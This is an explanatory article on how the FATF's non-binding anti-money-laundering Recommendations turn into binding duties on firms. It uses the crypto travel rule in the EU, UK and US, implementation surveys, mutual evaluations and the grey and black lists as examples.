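# How non-binding FATF standards become law for private firms, and whether chipmakers and cloud providers could be bound the same way

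## What is the FATF, and why are its Recommendations not law?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. It has no founding treaty. Its central text is a list of 40 Recommendations to countries, with interpretive notes that give the detail. The Recommendations are not legally binding, but they reach private firms across most of the world because countries enact rules that follow them. A bank in Nigeria or Peru, for example, must find out who its customers are or face a penalty under its own country's rules. This arrangement also interests people who want common rules for companies that make advanced AI chips or rent out the computing power those chips supply.

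The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. The summit's economic declaration described it in one short paragraph under drug issues. Its task, according to Sara De Vido's legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), was to assess what existing cooperation had achieved in keeping money launderers out of the banking system. The sixteen original members drew up forty Recommendations in the first year. Governments added terrorist financing to the remit after the attacks of September 2001, and by 2012 it also covered the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The FATF was formally temporary for three decades, and its mandate had to be renewed periodically until ministers made it open-ended in 2019.

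### Who decides and who follows

The FATF's 40 members are 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. "Jurisdiction" is the usual word because some members, such as Hong Kong, are not states. Members include the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil and most of Western Europe. Russia is still listed as a member, though the other members suspended it in 2023.

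Members meet as the Plenary at least three times a year. The Plenary adopts the standards and decides who may join. It takes decisions by consensus under paragraph 19 of the FATF's charter, the *Mandate* (2019). The charter doesn't define consensus, but in diplomatic practice it usually means that a proposal passes if no member maintains an objection, so a majority cannot impose a new standard on a minority that objects. The FATF also has no independent executive. The Plenary appoints the President for two years, and a secretariat housed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris works on the President's instructions.

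Most of the countries that apply the standards are not members of the Plenary that writes them. They participate through nine FATF-style regional bodies, which cover areas including the Caribbean, West Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific. These bodies are associate members of the FATF and commit to endorse the Recommendations, run peer reviews of their own member countries by the agreed method and publish the results. *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 11-13 February 2026* (FATF, 2026) puts the whole network at more than 200 jurisdictions. Fewer than one in five of these are members of the Plenary.

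The regional bodies may attend and help with the drafting, and the FATF has recently begun to invite individual countries as guests. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand are to sit in the Plenary and its working groups for a year from October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Barbados, Namibia, Thailand join FATF guest initiative to boost global fight* (2026). But under the charter, the decision-making Plenary still consists of members.

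### A commitment that creates no obligation

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, so a state that breaks it is legally answerable to the others. A statute is a law passed by a national legislature. A regulation here means a rule that a ministry or agency makes under a power granted by statute. Statutes and regulations bind people and companies within a country, usually with penalties for violations. Lawyers call all three hard law. Soft law means agreed international rules that create no legal obligation.

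The FATF's Mandate sets out commitments that are not meant to be legally binding. In paragraph 6, member jurisdictions commit to "endorse and fully implement the FATF Recommendations" and to undergo peer reviews, known as mutual evaluations, which the FATF will publish. Paragraph 48 reads, in full: "This Mandate is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations."

Paragraphs 6 and 48 of the Mandate are compatible. Under paragraph 6, each government has publicly stated what it intends to do and agreed in advance to let its peers check. It cannot later complain that foreign examiners are interfering or that it never accepted the standard. Paragraph 48 removes the legal remedy. Because the commitment to implement is itself a clause of the Mandate, a government that ignores it breaks a promise but does not breach any law, and no other government gains a legal claim against it. In the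 declaration they issued with the FATF's 2019 text, ministers used the phrase "a sustained public and political commitment".

Paragraph 48 concerns the Mandate and does not mention the Recommendations. The Recommendations lack legal force because governments never gave the Plenary the power to bind anyone, by treaty or otherwise. De Vido observes that the version of the Mandate she examined, from 2012, never used "parties", the ordinary word for states that have joined a treaty.

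The wording is almost certainly deliberate. The 2012 version committed members to "endorse and implement" the Recommendations. In 2019 ministers strengthened that to "fully implement" but left paragraph 48 unchanged, choosing to ask more of one another as a political matter. They did so again in Washington in April 2026, when they committed to lead by example in "full, swift and effective implementation", according to the announcement of the FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026).

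One benefit of this choice for governments is speed. In October 2018 the Plenary revised Recommendation 15 to cover virtual assets, the FATF's term for cryptocurrencies and similar tokens. Eight months later, in June 2019, it added an interpretive note on how the standards apply to businesses that deal in them. States that amend a treaty normally have to wait for one another's ratifications, and a party that does not ratify is often not bound by the amendment.

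### How Recommendation 10 is worded

Recommendation 10 deals with customer due diligence, the work of establishing who a customer is, and it is the model for the know-your-customer duties that banks live under. Its central sentence, in the text of 2012, begins: "Financial institutions should be required to undertake customer due diligence (CDD) measures when". Four occasions follow:

- when the institution starts a business relationship;
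- when it carries out a one-off transaction above a threshold of 15,000 dollars or euros, or certain wire transfers;
- when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing;
- when it doubts the identification data that it already holds.

The institution identifies the customer and checks the identity against reliable, independent documents or data. It also identifies the beneficial owner, meaning the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and takes reasonable steps to verify that person's identity. It finds out what the relationship is for and monitors the account for as long as the relationship lasts. An institution that cannot do these things should be required to turn the customer away or end the relationship, and should consider reporting the customer as suspicious.

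The words "should be required to" show that the sentence is addressed to governments, which are meant to impose the requirement on banks. Under a further sentence, the principle that institutions carry out due diligence should be set out in law, but each country may choose whether to impose the specific duties by law or by other enforceable means, such as a regulator's binding rules.

The United Kingdom's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 cover the same matter but impose a binding duty on firms themselves. Under regulation 27, a "relevant person must apply customer due diligence measures" in a list of situations close to the FATF's. Those who fail to comply can be fined or prosecuted under the same regulations. If a bank opened an anonymous account in a country with no such rule, the FATF would have nothing to enforce against the bank and would give the country a poor mark.

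The drafting is not perfectly consistent. Under a line near the end of Recommendation 10, financial institutions themselves "should also apply this Recommendation" to existing customers, according to materiality and risk. But the FATF has no authority to instruct banks, and assessors read the line as one more thing that a country should have in its rules.

The FATF explains in the glossary to its Recommendations that, for assessing compliance, "should" has the same meaning as "must". A government can therefore fail its evaluation for not adopting a measure that it has no legal duty to adopt.

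### Obligation, precision and delegation

A plain division into binding and non-binding rules misses a good deal of this. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), work with three dimensions on which an international arrangement can be more or less legal. Obligation is the degree to which states are legally bound. Precision is how exactly the rules define the conduct that they call for. Delegation is how far states have handed authority to third parties to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Law is hard, in their account, when it is high on all three, and softness begins wherever an arrangement weakens on any one of them. (That is a broader sense of "soft law" than the usual one. A binding treaty full of vague promises would count as somewhat soft for Abbott and Snidal, although it certainly creates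 obligations.)

The FATF's position is lopsided. On obligation it sits at or near the bottom, for the reasons already given.

The Recommendations are more precise than many binding treaties. Recommendation 10 has a monetary threshold, a list of triggering events and a list of measures, and the interpretive notes and glossary add further detail. The drafters deliberately limited this precision by leaving institutions to decide how far to take each measure according to risk. The FATF (2012) also introduces *The FATF Recommendations* as a standard that countries "should implement through measures adapted to their particular circumstances". In February 2025 the Plenary increased this flexibility by requiring countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where risks are low.

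Delegation is harder to classify, because members have delegated little authority over the rules but more over monitoring. No court or arbitrator hears disputes about what a Recommendation means. The members who write the rules also interpret them, and they act by consensus. But examiners from other countries assess each jurisdiction's laws and how well those laws work, and the Plenary adopts and publishes the reports. In February 2026 it adopted those on Austria, Italy and Singapore. States have therefore given up a fair amount of control over how the world sees their laws, while keeping the right to decide what those laws are.

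### Has practice turned the standards into custom?

Some lawyers think it is out of date to say that the FATF standards impose no legal obligation. They describe the standards as "quasi-hard" law, or argue that the standards have become or are becoming customary international law, which binds states without any treaty.

Nearly every jurisdiction has joined the FATF's global network, and countries that played no part in drafting the Recommendations have rewritten their statutes to match them. The United Nations Security Council "strongly urged" all states to implement the Recommendations in resolutions 1617 (2005) and 2462 (2019). The FATF has also come to look much less like a task force. De Vido noted in 2015 that it worked as a permanent body, that its compliance system had a concrete effect on members' legislation, and that ministers had never rejected a document it adopted. She counted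 it among the networks that were becoming international organisations in practice, though not formally. Governments that don't meet the standards can also expect to be publicly listed, which may bring financial trouble. These consequences are more serious than those for breaching many treaties.

"Quasi-hard" is a fair description of the Recommendations' effects, but it is of little use as a legal classification, because no legal consequence follows from being nearly binding.

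A more serious argument is that the Recommendations have become customary international law. Custom requires a general practice among states and a belief among them that the law requires it. The second is harder to show. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had to accept a particular method of drawing sea boundaries, partly because many other states had used it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because states often act alike out of convenience or courtesy, and it wanted evidence that they had acted from a sense of legal duty.

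By that standard, paragraph 48 is evidence against a customary rule requiring states to follow the FATF standards. It is not conclusive, since a non-binding text can come to express a customary rule if states later treat it as one. But in 2019, when the practice was already close to universal, the governments most closely involved with the standards restated that their arrangement was not meant to create legal obligations. It is therefore hard to argue that those governments believe the law obliges them. Many other jurisdictions wanted to stay off a FATF list, which explains their legislation even if they felt no legal duty.

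The Security Council's wording also suggests that the Recommendations are not binding in themselves. When the Council means to bind states, it "decides" that they "shall" act, as it did in resolution 1373 of 2001, which obliges every state to freeze terrorists' funds. It has only urged states to follow the Recommendations as a whole. Some parts of the standards do restate binding law. For example, the FATF's list of amendments includes changes made in 2015 and 2017 to bring the notes on Recommendations 5 and 7 into line with Council resolutions. The obligations in those parts come from the Council and would remain if the FATF closed.

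Another problem is what the customary rule would contain. The Plenary has amended the Recommendations many times since 2012, most recently in June 2026. Customary law does not change because forty members reached consensus at a meeting, so a lawyer who argues that the Recommendations are custom would have to say which version had become binding, and how a state could be bound by details that it is also free to adapt. A thin rule, perhaps that states must take some action against money laundering, is easier to defend, but it would leave out almost everything that makes Recommendation 10 useful. It would also bind states rather than banks, so a bank would still have no duty to ask for a passport until its own legislature or regulator imposed one.

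## How does a Recommendation become a duty on a firm?

A crypto exchange in Frankfurt that sends a customer's coins to another exchange must also send the customer's name. An EU regulation has required this since 30 December 2024, five and a half years after the FATF finished the underlying standard. That standard builds on Recommendation 16, on payment transparency, which calls on countries to make banks pass on the names and account details of payer and payee with a wire transfer. Investigators who find one end of a payment can then identify the person at the other end. In crypto, the requirement is called the travel rule because the data must travel with the money.

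Crypto firms needed a separate channel for sending the names of sender and recipient. A bank wire is a message from one bank to another, with fields for those names. A transfer on a blockchain, the shared ledger on which most crypto changes hands, shows only the two parties' addresses, which are long strings of characters. The firms had little commercial reason to build the channel until a law made them.

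### From Recommendation 15 to a test that countries can fail

According to the law firm A&O Shearman, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors asked the FATF in July 2018 to clarify by October how its standards applied to crypto. The Plenary met the deadline by amending Recommendation 15, which covers new technologies. Under the new paragraph, countries should ensure that "virtual asset service providers" are regulated to prevent money laundering, licensed or registered, and monitored for compliance.

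The FATF added a definition of these providers, commonly called crypto firms, to its glossary. It covers anyone who, as a business and on behalf of someone else, exchanges crypto for ordinary money or other crypto, transfers it, keeps it safe, or provides financial services connected with the sale of a new token. It excludes people who move their own coins. The amended Recommendation did not set a threshold or list the required data, so a legislator could not have drafted a travel rule from it.

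The interpretive note supplied the detail. FATF's *Public Statement* (2019), issued that February, contained a draft that was final except for paragraph 7(b), the travel rule. The FATF held that paragraph back for written comments and a private-sector consultation in May, then adopted the whole note in June.

The consultation changed little, to judge by the adopted text as reprinted in FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021). The final paragraph requires the sending firm to submit the data "immediately and securely", words that the draft lacked, and it extends the same obligations to banks that handle crypto transfers for customers. A sentence allowing the data to travel separately from the coins moved into a footnote. The central demand survived intact:

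- The sending firm obtains and holds accurate information about its own customer, and the required information about the recipient, and passes both on.
- The receiving firm obtains and holds the information about the sender, along with accurate information about its own customer.
- Both make the information available to the authorities on request.

The note requires the same data as the rules for wire transfers, which call for the names and account numbers of both parties, plus one further detail about the sender: an address, a national identity number, a customer number, or a date and place of birth. A country may require only the names and account numbers for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. The note also lowers the threshold for customer due diligence on one-off transactions to 1,000, from 15,000 for banks.

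At this point a country could have ignored the note at little risk, because examiners had no agreed way to assess compliance with it. The Plenary settled on one in October 2019. From then on, as the FATF (2019) announced in *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 16-18 October 2019*, examiners would look specifically at crypto, and countries already evaluated would have to report back on it during their follow-up. Without the follow-up requirement, a country examined in 2018 could have waited until the late 2020s to be assessed on crypto, because full evaluations came roughly a decade apart. The method now contains nine criteria on crypto, numbered 15.3 to 15.11. The travel rule falls under 15.9, together with the other preventive measures that firms must take.

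### The national half of the chain

A government now has to decide how to respond to the note, and it may ban crypto businesses altogether. China did so, and in 2020 it was rated "largely compliant" with Recommendation 15, the second-best of four grades. In FATF surveys, the share of responding jurisdictions that had chosen a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% by 2026.

A government that permits crypto needs a legal basis for the duty, which may be a new statute or a regulation under an existing one. A regulator then settles details the legislation leaves open, such as how a firm should treat a transfer that arrives without names.

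Countries apply these rules to particular companies through licensing. Under the interpretive note, a crypto firm should need a licence or registration at least in the country where it was created, and other countries may require one if it serves customers there. The note calls for a supervisor with power to inspect firms, compel them to provide information, fine them and withdraw the licence they need to stay in business. Penalties should apply to directors and senior managers as well as the company. The supervisor has to be a public authority, not an industry body. Countries may choose which authority to use, and the FATF's guidance lists central banks, securities regulators and tax authorities among those they have picked.

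The firm meets the duty mostly with software and a compliance officer. On the withdrawal form, the customer states who the recipient is and which exchange holds the recipient's account. The firm checks the answers against its records, sends a message to the other exchange, and may block the withdrawal if something is missing.

A newer change to Recommendation 16 is still going through this process. In June 2025 the FATF (2025) made name, address and date of birth the standard data that should accompany cross-border payments above 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals. That same month Malta's supervisor, the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit (FIAU), told the firms it oversees about the change in *FATF Updates* (2025). The FATF published the method for assessing countries in October 2025 and approved a consultation on guidance in June 2026. The change is due to take effect by the end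 of 2030. Maltese firms therefore have years of warning, but a notice about a future standard does not oblige them to change their payment messages.

### Three legal systems, three forms of the duty

**The European Union.** The EU put the travel rule into Regulation 2023/1113, adopted in May 2023. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state, so a firm in Lisbon must obey it as it would a Portuguese statute. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but leaves each to pass its own law. The EU used directives for most of its know-your-customer rules, including the 2018 directive that first covered crypto exchanges, which member states had to write into national law by January 2020. A newer regulation will take over most of the know-your-customer duties from July 2027.

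Article 14 of Regulation 2023/1113 requires the sending firm to provide the sender's name, blockchain address and account number with each transfer. The firm must also provide either the sender's postal address, identity-document number and customer number, or the sender's date and place of birth. For the recipient, it must provide a name, blockchain address and account number. It must verify the sender's details and send all the information before or at the same time as the coins. These requirements apply to transfers of any size. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required less information for small transfers, in line with the FATF, but the EU's legislators removed this exception, partly because senders can easily split a crypto payment into smaller ones.

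Even under a directly applicable regulation, national governments set the penalties, and national authorities, such as BaFin in Germany, license and supervise the firms. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, has issued guidelines on how to handle incomplete data.

**The United Kingdom.** In July 2022 the Treasury used existing powers, rather than a new Act of Parliament, to add the travel rule to the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 as Part 7A, which took effect on 1 September 2023. Regulation 64C requires a crypto firm sending a transfer to another crypto firm to include the names and account numbers of the sender and recipient. If one of the firms is outside the UK and the transfer is worth 1,000 euros or more, the sending firm must also include one of the further details about the sender that the FATF lists. These requirements are nearly the same as those in the FATF standard.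 The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) registers and supervises crypto firms.

**The United States.** The US already had a travel rule. Since 1996, a regulation under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute, has required financial institutions to pass on information with transfers of $3,000 or more (31 CFR 1010.410). The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, had treated crypto exchanges as money transmitters since 2013. In May 2019 it issued guidance explaining that the rule covered their crypto transfers too.

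In guidance of this kind, the agency explains how it reads an existing duty and doesn't create a new one. A firm that disagrees can argue the point in court. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed to make the rule cover crypto expressly and to cut the threshold to 250 dollars for transfers that start or end abroad. The threshold was still 3,000 dollars in August 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). FinCEN registers the firms, the Internal Revenue Service examines them, and most states also require a licence.

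| | FATF standard | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Recommendations 15 and 16 with their notes | Regulation 2023/1113, Articles 14 to 17 | Money Laundering Regulations 2017, Part 7A | 31 CFR 1010.410, read with FinCEN's 2019 guidance |
| Start date for crypto | Adopted June 2019 | 30 December 2024 | 1 September 2023 | Rule from 1996, guidance from May 2019 |
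| Threshold | Reduced data allowed below 1,000 dollars or euros | None | Reduced data below 1,000 euros across borders | No duty below 3,000 dollars |
| Sender's data | Name, account number, one further detail | Name, blockchain address, account number, and either postal address with two identifying numbers or date and place of birth | Name, account number, one further detail above the threshold | Name, account number, address |
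| Recipient's data | Name, account number | Name, blockchain address, account number | Name, account number | Name, address and account number, so far as the sending firm has received them |
| Supervisor | A public authority of the country's choice | National authorities | FCA | FinCEN, the Internal Revenue Service and state regulators |

Some national rules predate the corresponding FATF standards. FinCEN published its guidance about six weeks before the FATF adopted the interpretive note, and the American rule for wire transfers is older than the FATF's first standard on the subject, which dates from October 2001. The EU's directive on crypto exchanges also came several months before the change to Recommendation 15. Powerful members had their own rules and helped write the standard that other countries then copied. The UK's Part 7A is a clearer case of a standard producing a national rule,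 since it reproduces the FATF's threshold and data list and came three years later.

### What happens to a transfer of 900 euros

Suppose a customer of an exchange in Lisbon sends crypto worth 900 euros to a friend's account at an exchange in Chicago. The Portuguese firm must comply with Article 14 in full. It collects the friend's name, account number and blockchain address, and checks the information it holds about its own customer. Then it sends the American firm all the required information, including the customer's date and place of birth or the details Article 14 accepts instead. If it cannot ensure compliance, it may not carry out the transfer.

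The American firm has no duty under the travel rule for this payment, because 900 euros is far below the 3,000-dollar threshold. Section 1010.410 does not require it to obtain the sender's name or keep the message from Lisbon. The firm must still run a general anti-money-laundering programme, which includes knowing its own customer, and it might have to report a suspicious pattern. If the same customer had used a British exchange, regulation 64C would have required only the two names and account numbers, because the transfer is below 1,000 euros.

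The FATF's standard would have required the American firm to obtain and keep at least the names and account numbers, even for a payment this small. For this payment, EU law requires more than the standard, UK law matches it, and US law requires less.

If the friend sends the money back, the Chicago exchange may lawfully transmit the coins without any names. Articles 16 and 17 still require the Lisbon exchange to detect the missing information and decide, according to risk, whether to reject or return the transfer, suspend it, or ask for the data before crediting its customer. It cannot stop coins from arriving at its blockchain address, but it can hold them. If the Chicago exchange repeatedly fails to provide data, the Lisbon exchange must report the failure to its supervisor and take steps that can end in refusing the Chicago exchange's transfers. The Chicago exchange may start to send names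 because its European counterparts insist on them, even though no American law requires it to.

The FCA took a softer approach. In August 2023 it told British firms that when a transfer arrives from a country without a travel rule, they should consider that country's position when deciding whether to release the coins.

The FATF rated the United States largely compliant with Recommendation 15 in 2020, despite its 3,000-dollar threshold for the travel rule, and gave the United Kingdom the same rating in 2022, the year before its travel rule took effect. The rating also covers licensing, supervision, sanctions and cooperation, so a country can miss part of the Recommendation and still be rated largely compliant. The FATF Plenary adopted the next evaluation report on the United States in October 2026, for publication that December, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action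 against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

### How many countries have legislated, and how many enforce

The FATF surveys its global network every year. Its seventh *Targeted Update* on crypto, published in July 2026, reported that 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions (83%) had passed travel-rule legislation (FATF, 2026).

| Survey | Had passed legislation | Jurisdictions answering | Share |
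|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 90 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 94 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 117 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 | 109 | 83% |

This is fast for international rules on private business, but the latest increase is smaller than the percentages suggest. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of jurisdictions with a law rose by six, while the number answering fell by eight, from 117 to 109. If 117 had answered in 2026 and none of the extra eight had a law, the share with a law would have been 78%.

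The survey also left out some laggards. It did not put the question to jurisdictions that had yet to decide how to treat crypto, and 58 of the network's 205 jurisdictions did not respond. The 91 jurisdictions make up 44% of the whole network, but that figure understates adoption because the network includes 21 respondents with a complete ban, which don't need a travel rule.

Enforcement lags well behind legislation. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 had never issued a finding or directive, or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action, on the travel rule. (The update's summary calls this "almost half", but 55 of 91 is 60%.) The FATF says this may be because many of the laws are new, or because supervisors are working with firms to fix problems before punishing anyone.

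All of these numbers are self-reported, and the FATF did not verify them. In its peer reviews, only 43 of the 149 jurisdictions assessed by April 2026 met or mostly met criterion 15.9, which includes the travel rule. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the criterion also covers other duties, such as customer due diligence, and some of the ratings are several years old. But the gap is too wide to treat 83% as the share of countries where the rule works.

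The FATF's country table includes governments that have taken only some of the steps needed to bind crypto firms. Ukraine reports that it has passed a travel rule, but it is still working on legislation to license crypto firms and has not inspected any. Pakistan has both a travel rule and a licensing law but reports no inspections and no enforcement. Argentina, a full member of the FATF, licenses and inspects crypto firms but has no travel rule. The FATF already monitors the governments where most crypto business takes place, since the table covers its members and other jurisdictions with large crypto sectors, which together account for about 97% of the world market.

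In October 2026 the Plenary agreed to press these governments harder, with a targeted review of jurisdictions that have important crypto sectors and a faster follow-up process for those with gaps, according to The Tribune's report on the FATF's statement. The ordinary evaluation cycle is evidently too slow for an industry that can quickly move its customers to a platform in another country. The results are due in June and October 2027.

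### Who gains while adoption is uneven

Offshore firms, which serve customers in countries where they have no office and often no licence, gain most visibly. According to the FATF, some ask for less identification and use the savings on compliance to charge lower prices. Some advise users to hide their location with a virtual private network. The FATF gives no figures for the price difference, but lower prices are plausible because a licensed exchange pays for staff, software and rejected transfers that its offshore competitor avoids.

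Licensed firms lose customers to these competitors. They can verify their own customers alone, but the travel rule also requires them to exchange names with counterparties, which they cannot do when a counterparty has no system to receive them. The first countries to legislate therefore impose costs on their own firms, while much of the benefit comes only after other countries follow. Investigators also lose the trail of names at the first exchange that doesn't record them.

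The FATF cites the case of a Cambodian financial group as evidence of the harm from uneven implementation. Authorities found that the group had laundered at least 4 billion dollars between August 2021 and January 2025, including proceeds of fraud and of North Korean thefts. The case shows the harm a poorly controlled intermediary can do, but it doesn't show how much of the money a travel rule would have stopped.

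The effect on honest customers is mixed. Those in the EU hand over more personal data, which a firm abroad may then hold under weaker privacy law, while those who choose an unlicensed platform have less protection if it fails. Some users will avoid firms altogether and hold their coins in their own wallets. A transfer between two such wallets involves no regulated firm, so nobody has a duty to collect names. Article 14 covers self-held wallets only when a firm is involved in the transfer. When a customer sends more than 1,000 euros to a self-held wallet, the EU firm must check whether the wallet belongs to that customer.

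Governments have begun to use access to their markets as leverage over offshore firms. Of 114 jurisdictions with licensing or registration requirements, 39 also apply them to certain firms based abroad. The requirements typically apply when a firm advertises to residents, signs them up as customers, or uses the country's payment systems. Authorities have issued public warnings about firms that don't respond, had their apps removed from stores, cut off their access to domestic banks and prosecuted them. Cutting off bank access works even when a crypto firm has no office in the country, because customers who want ordinary money still need a bank willing to deal with the firm.

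## Why do governments legislate when the Recommendations do not bind them?

Although no court can penalise a government for ignoring a Recommendation, officials from other countries will examine its laws and the FATF will publish the grades. A government with poor grades gets a deadline to improve. If it misses the deadline, the FATF can put it on a public list, which gives banks abroad reason to treat its citizens and companies with more caution. Many governments legislate before that happens. Some also have a legal duty to act, because parts of the standards restate Security Council resolutions and treaties that bind states.

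### The examination

Five or six assessors normally carry out a mutual evaluation, under procedures updated in October 2024 (FATF, 2024). Most are officials of other member governments, and the team must include at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement.

Work starts at least 18 months before the Plenary discusses the report. Seven months before the assessors arrive, the government submits an account of its laws, and other countries may comment on how well it has cooperated with their investigators. The assessors then visit, usually for about two weeks, and question ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. The government has to prove that it complies. If it has no evidence that its supervisors inspect banks, the assessors don't have to prove that the inspections aren't happening.

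The country receives two sets of grades:

- **Technical compliance** measures whether the required laws and institutions exist. Each of the 40 Recommendations gets one of four ratings: compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
- **Effectiveness** measures whether the system works. The assessors rate eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

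A government can therefore copy the Recommendations into law and still do badly. Good grades in the second set are much harder for poor countries to get. FATF President Giles Thomson said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries received the lowest rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

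Three reviewers from other countries or assessment bodies check the draft report, and the Plenary spends three to four hours on it. The Plenary can change the text only by consensus, so one friendly government cannot soften a report. After a final quality check, the FATF publishes the report. A country becomes subject to special review if it blocks prompt publication or refuses to join the FATF or a regional body.

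The procedures also give parliaments a reason to legislate quickly. When the FATF later checks progress, it counts only measures that are in force by the deadline for submitting information, so a pending bill does not count. The only exception is a law that parliament has already enacted, whose text is final and which will take effect before the Plenary meets.

Governments also have less time between evaluations than before, because the FATF (2022) set a six-year cycle for the current round.

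### Three years to repair, or one

After its evaluation, every country receives a list of key recommended actions, which it normally has three years to complete. Countries with good grades report on their own progress, while those with weaker grades enter "enhanced follow-up", in which outside experts check what they report. The weakest go to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), the FATF committee that runs the listing process.

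Six Recommendations count for more than the others in this sorting. They cover the crimes of money laundering (3) and terrorist financing (5), freezing terrorists' assets (6), customer due diligence (10), record-keeping (11) and reporting suspicious transactions (20). A country falls into a category if it meets any one of the conditions in that column.

| | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the ICRG |
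|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 5 or more rated partially compliant, or 1 rated non-compliant | 15 or more in the two lowest grades |
| The six core Recommendations | 1 or more rated partially compliant | 3 or more in the two lowest grades |
| The eleven outcomes | 6 rated moderate, or 1 rated low | 6 rated low, or 9 rated low or moderate with at least 2 low |

These thresholds are from October 2024, and the FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026. In the previous round, 20 poor technical ratings were enough on their own to send a country to the ICRG.

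The core Recommendations put particular pressure on legislatures because countries usually implement three of them (customer checks, record-keeping and suspicion reports) in the same anti-money-laundering act. If that act is seriously defective, the country can get three poor ratings, which is enough for a referral even if its other ratings are good.

Referral does not always lead to active review. The ICRG concentrates on countries that matter to the world's financial system, so it gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than 10 billion dollars of broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). It treats the least developed countries more gently. The FATF (2024) expected these new rules to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round.

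The FATF's announcement and its procedures differ on how this exemption works. Under the announcement, a least developed country is exempt unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. Under paragraph 154bis of the procedures, a least developed country above the 10-billion-dollar line is exempt from active review only if the ICRG agrees that it does not pose such a risk. Because decisions require consensus, a single delegation can block agreement, which would keep the country out of review under the announcement but subject to it under the procedures.

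A country under active review generally has one year to fix its main problems, or two if it is among the least developed. This observation period is its last chance to avoid being listed.

### The action plan and the grey list

If serious problems remain after the observation period, ICRG experts consult the country and draw up an action plan with deadlines. The FATF then seeks what it calls a "high-level political commitment" from the government. Once the Plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF publicly adds the country to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list.

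A grey-listed government has thus formally agreed to its plan, but refusing would have been worse. If a government won't commit, it can expect the FATF to issue a separate public warning about it to the rest of the world, which is how countries reach the black list.

Getting off the list takes longer than passing a law. The country reports to the ICRG's experts, usually at every second Plenary, or at every Plenary if it falls behind. When it has completed the plan, at least five of the experts visit to check that the reforms are operating and that ministers still support them. If the experts, the ICRG and the Plenary all fail to agree on whether the country should leave, it stays under review.

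Most items in current action plans concern enforcement. In its June 2026 statement, the FATF (2026) told many countries to demonstrate more investigations, better supervision or real penalties. One would expect this if governments pass most of the missing statutes earlier, during the observation period. But some plans still require changes to the law. Laos, for example, must correct defects in its rules under Recommendations 6, 7 and 10.

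Iraq is the clearest current case. MENAFATF, the regional body for the Middle East and North Africa, adopted its evaluation of Iraq in November 2024. Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list* reports that the FATF grey-listed Iraq in June 2026, eight years after Iraq had left an earlier monitoring process. Prime Minister Ali Al-Zaidi had taken office the month before.

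The second of the nine points in Iraq's plan requires it to establish "a legislative framework" for crypto firms, detect informal money-transfer businesses better, and apply effective penalties for breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. The FATF's statement does not specify what the crypto law must contain. Since Recommendation 15 lets countries ban the business, a clear statutory ban might be enough. If Iraq instead licenses crypto firms, it will have to make them identify customers and keep records as the standard requires. Other points cover terrorist-financing prosecutions, suspicious-transaction reports and the ownership of companies, so a crypto law alone will not get Iraq off the list.

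Rich jurisdictions change their laws under this pressure too. Monaco, which the FATF put on its grey list in June 2024, created an offence of presumed money laundering that makes prosecution easier. Convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. Monaco left the list in October 2026.

### The black list and Recommendation 19

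The black list is formally the list of "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), the FATF again asks other countries to apply enhanced due diligence to every jurisdiction on the list and, in the most serious cases, to impose countermeasures. Enhanced due diligence means extra checks, so a bank might ask where a customer's money came from, require a senior manager to approve the account, and watch its transactions more closely.

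These were the lists after the Plenary of 28 to 30 October 2026, which removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added nobody:

| Status | Jurisdictions | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list (18) | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen | Take the published findings into account when assessing risk |
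| Black list, without countermeasures (1) | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
| Black list, with countermeasures (2) | Iran, North Korea | Enhanced due diligence and countermeasures |

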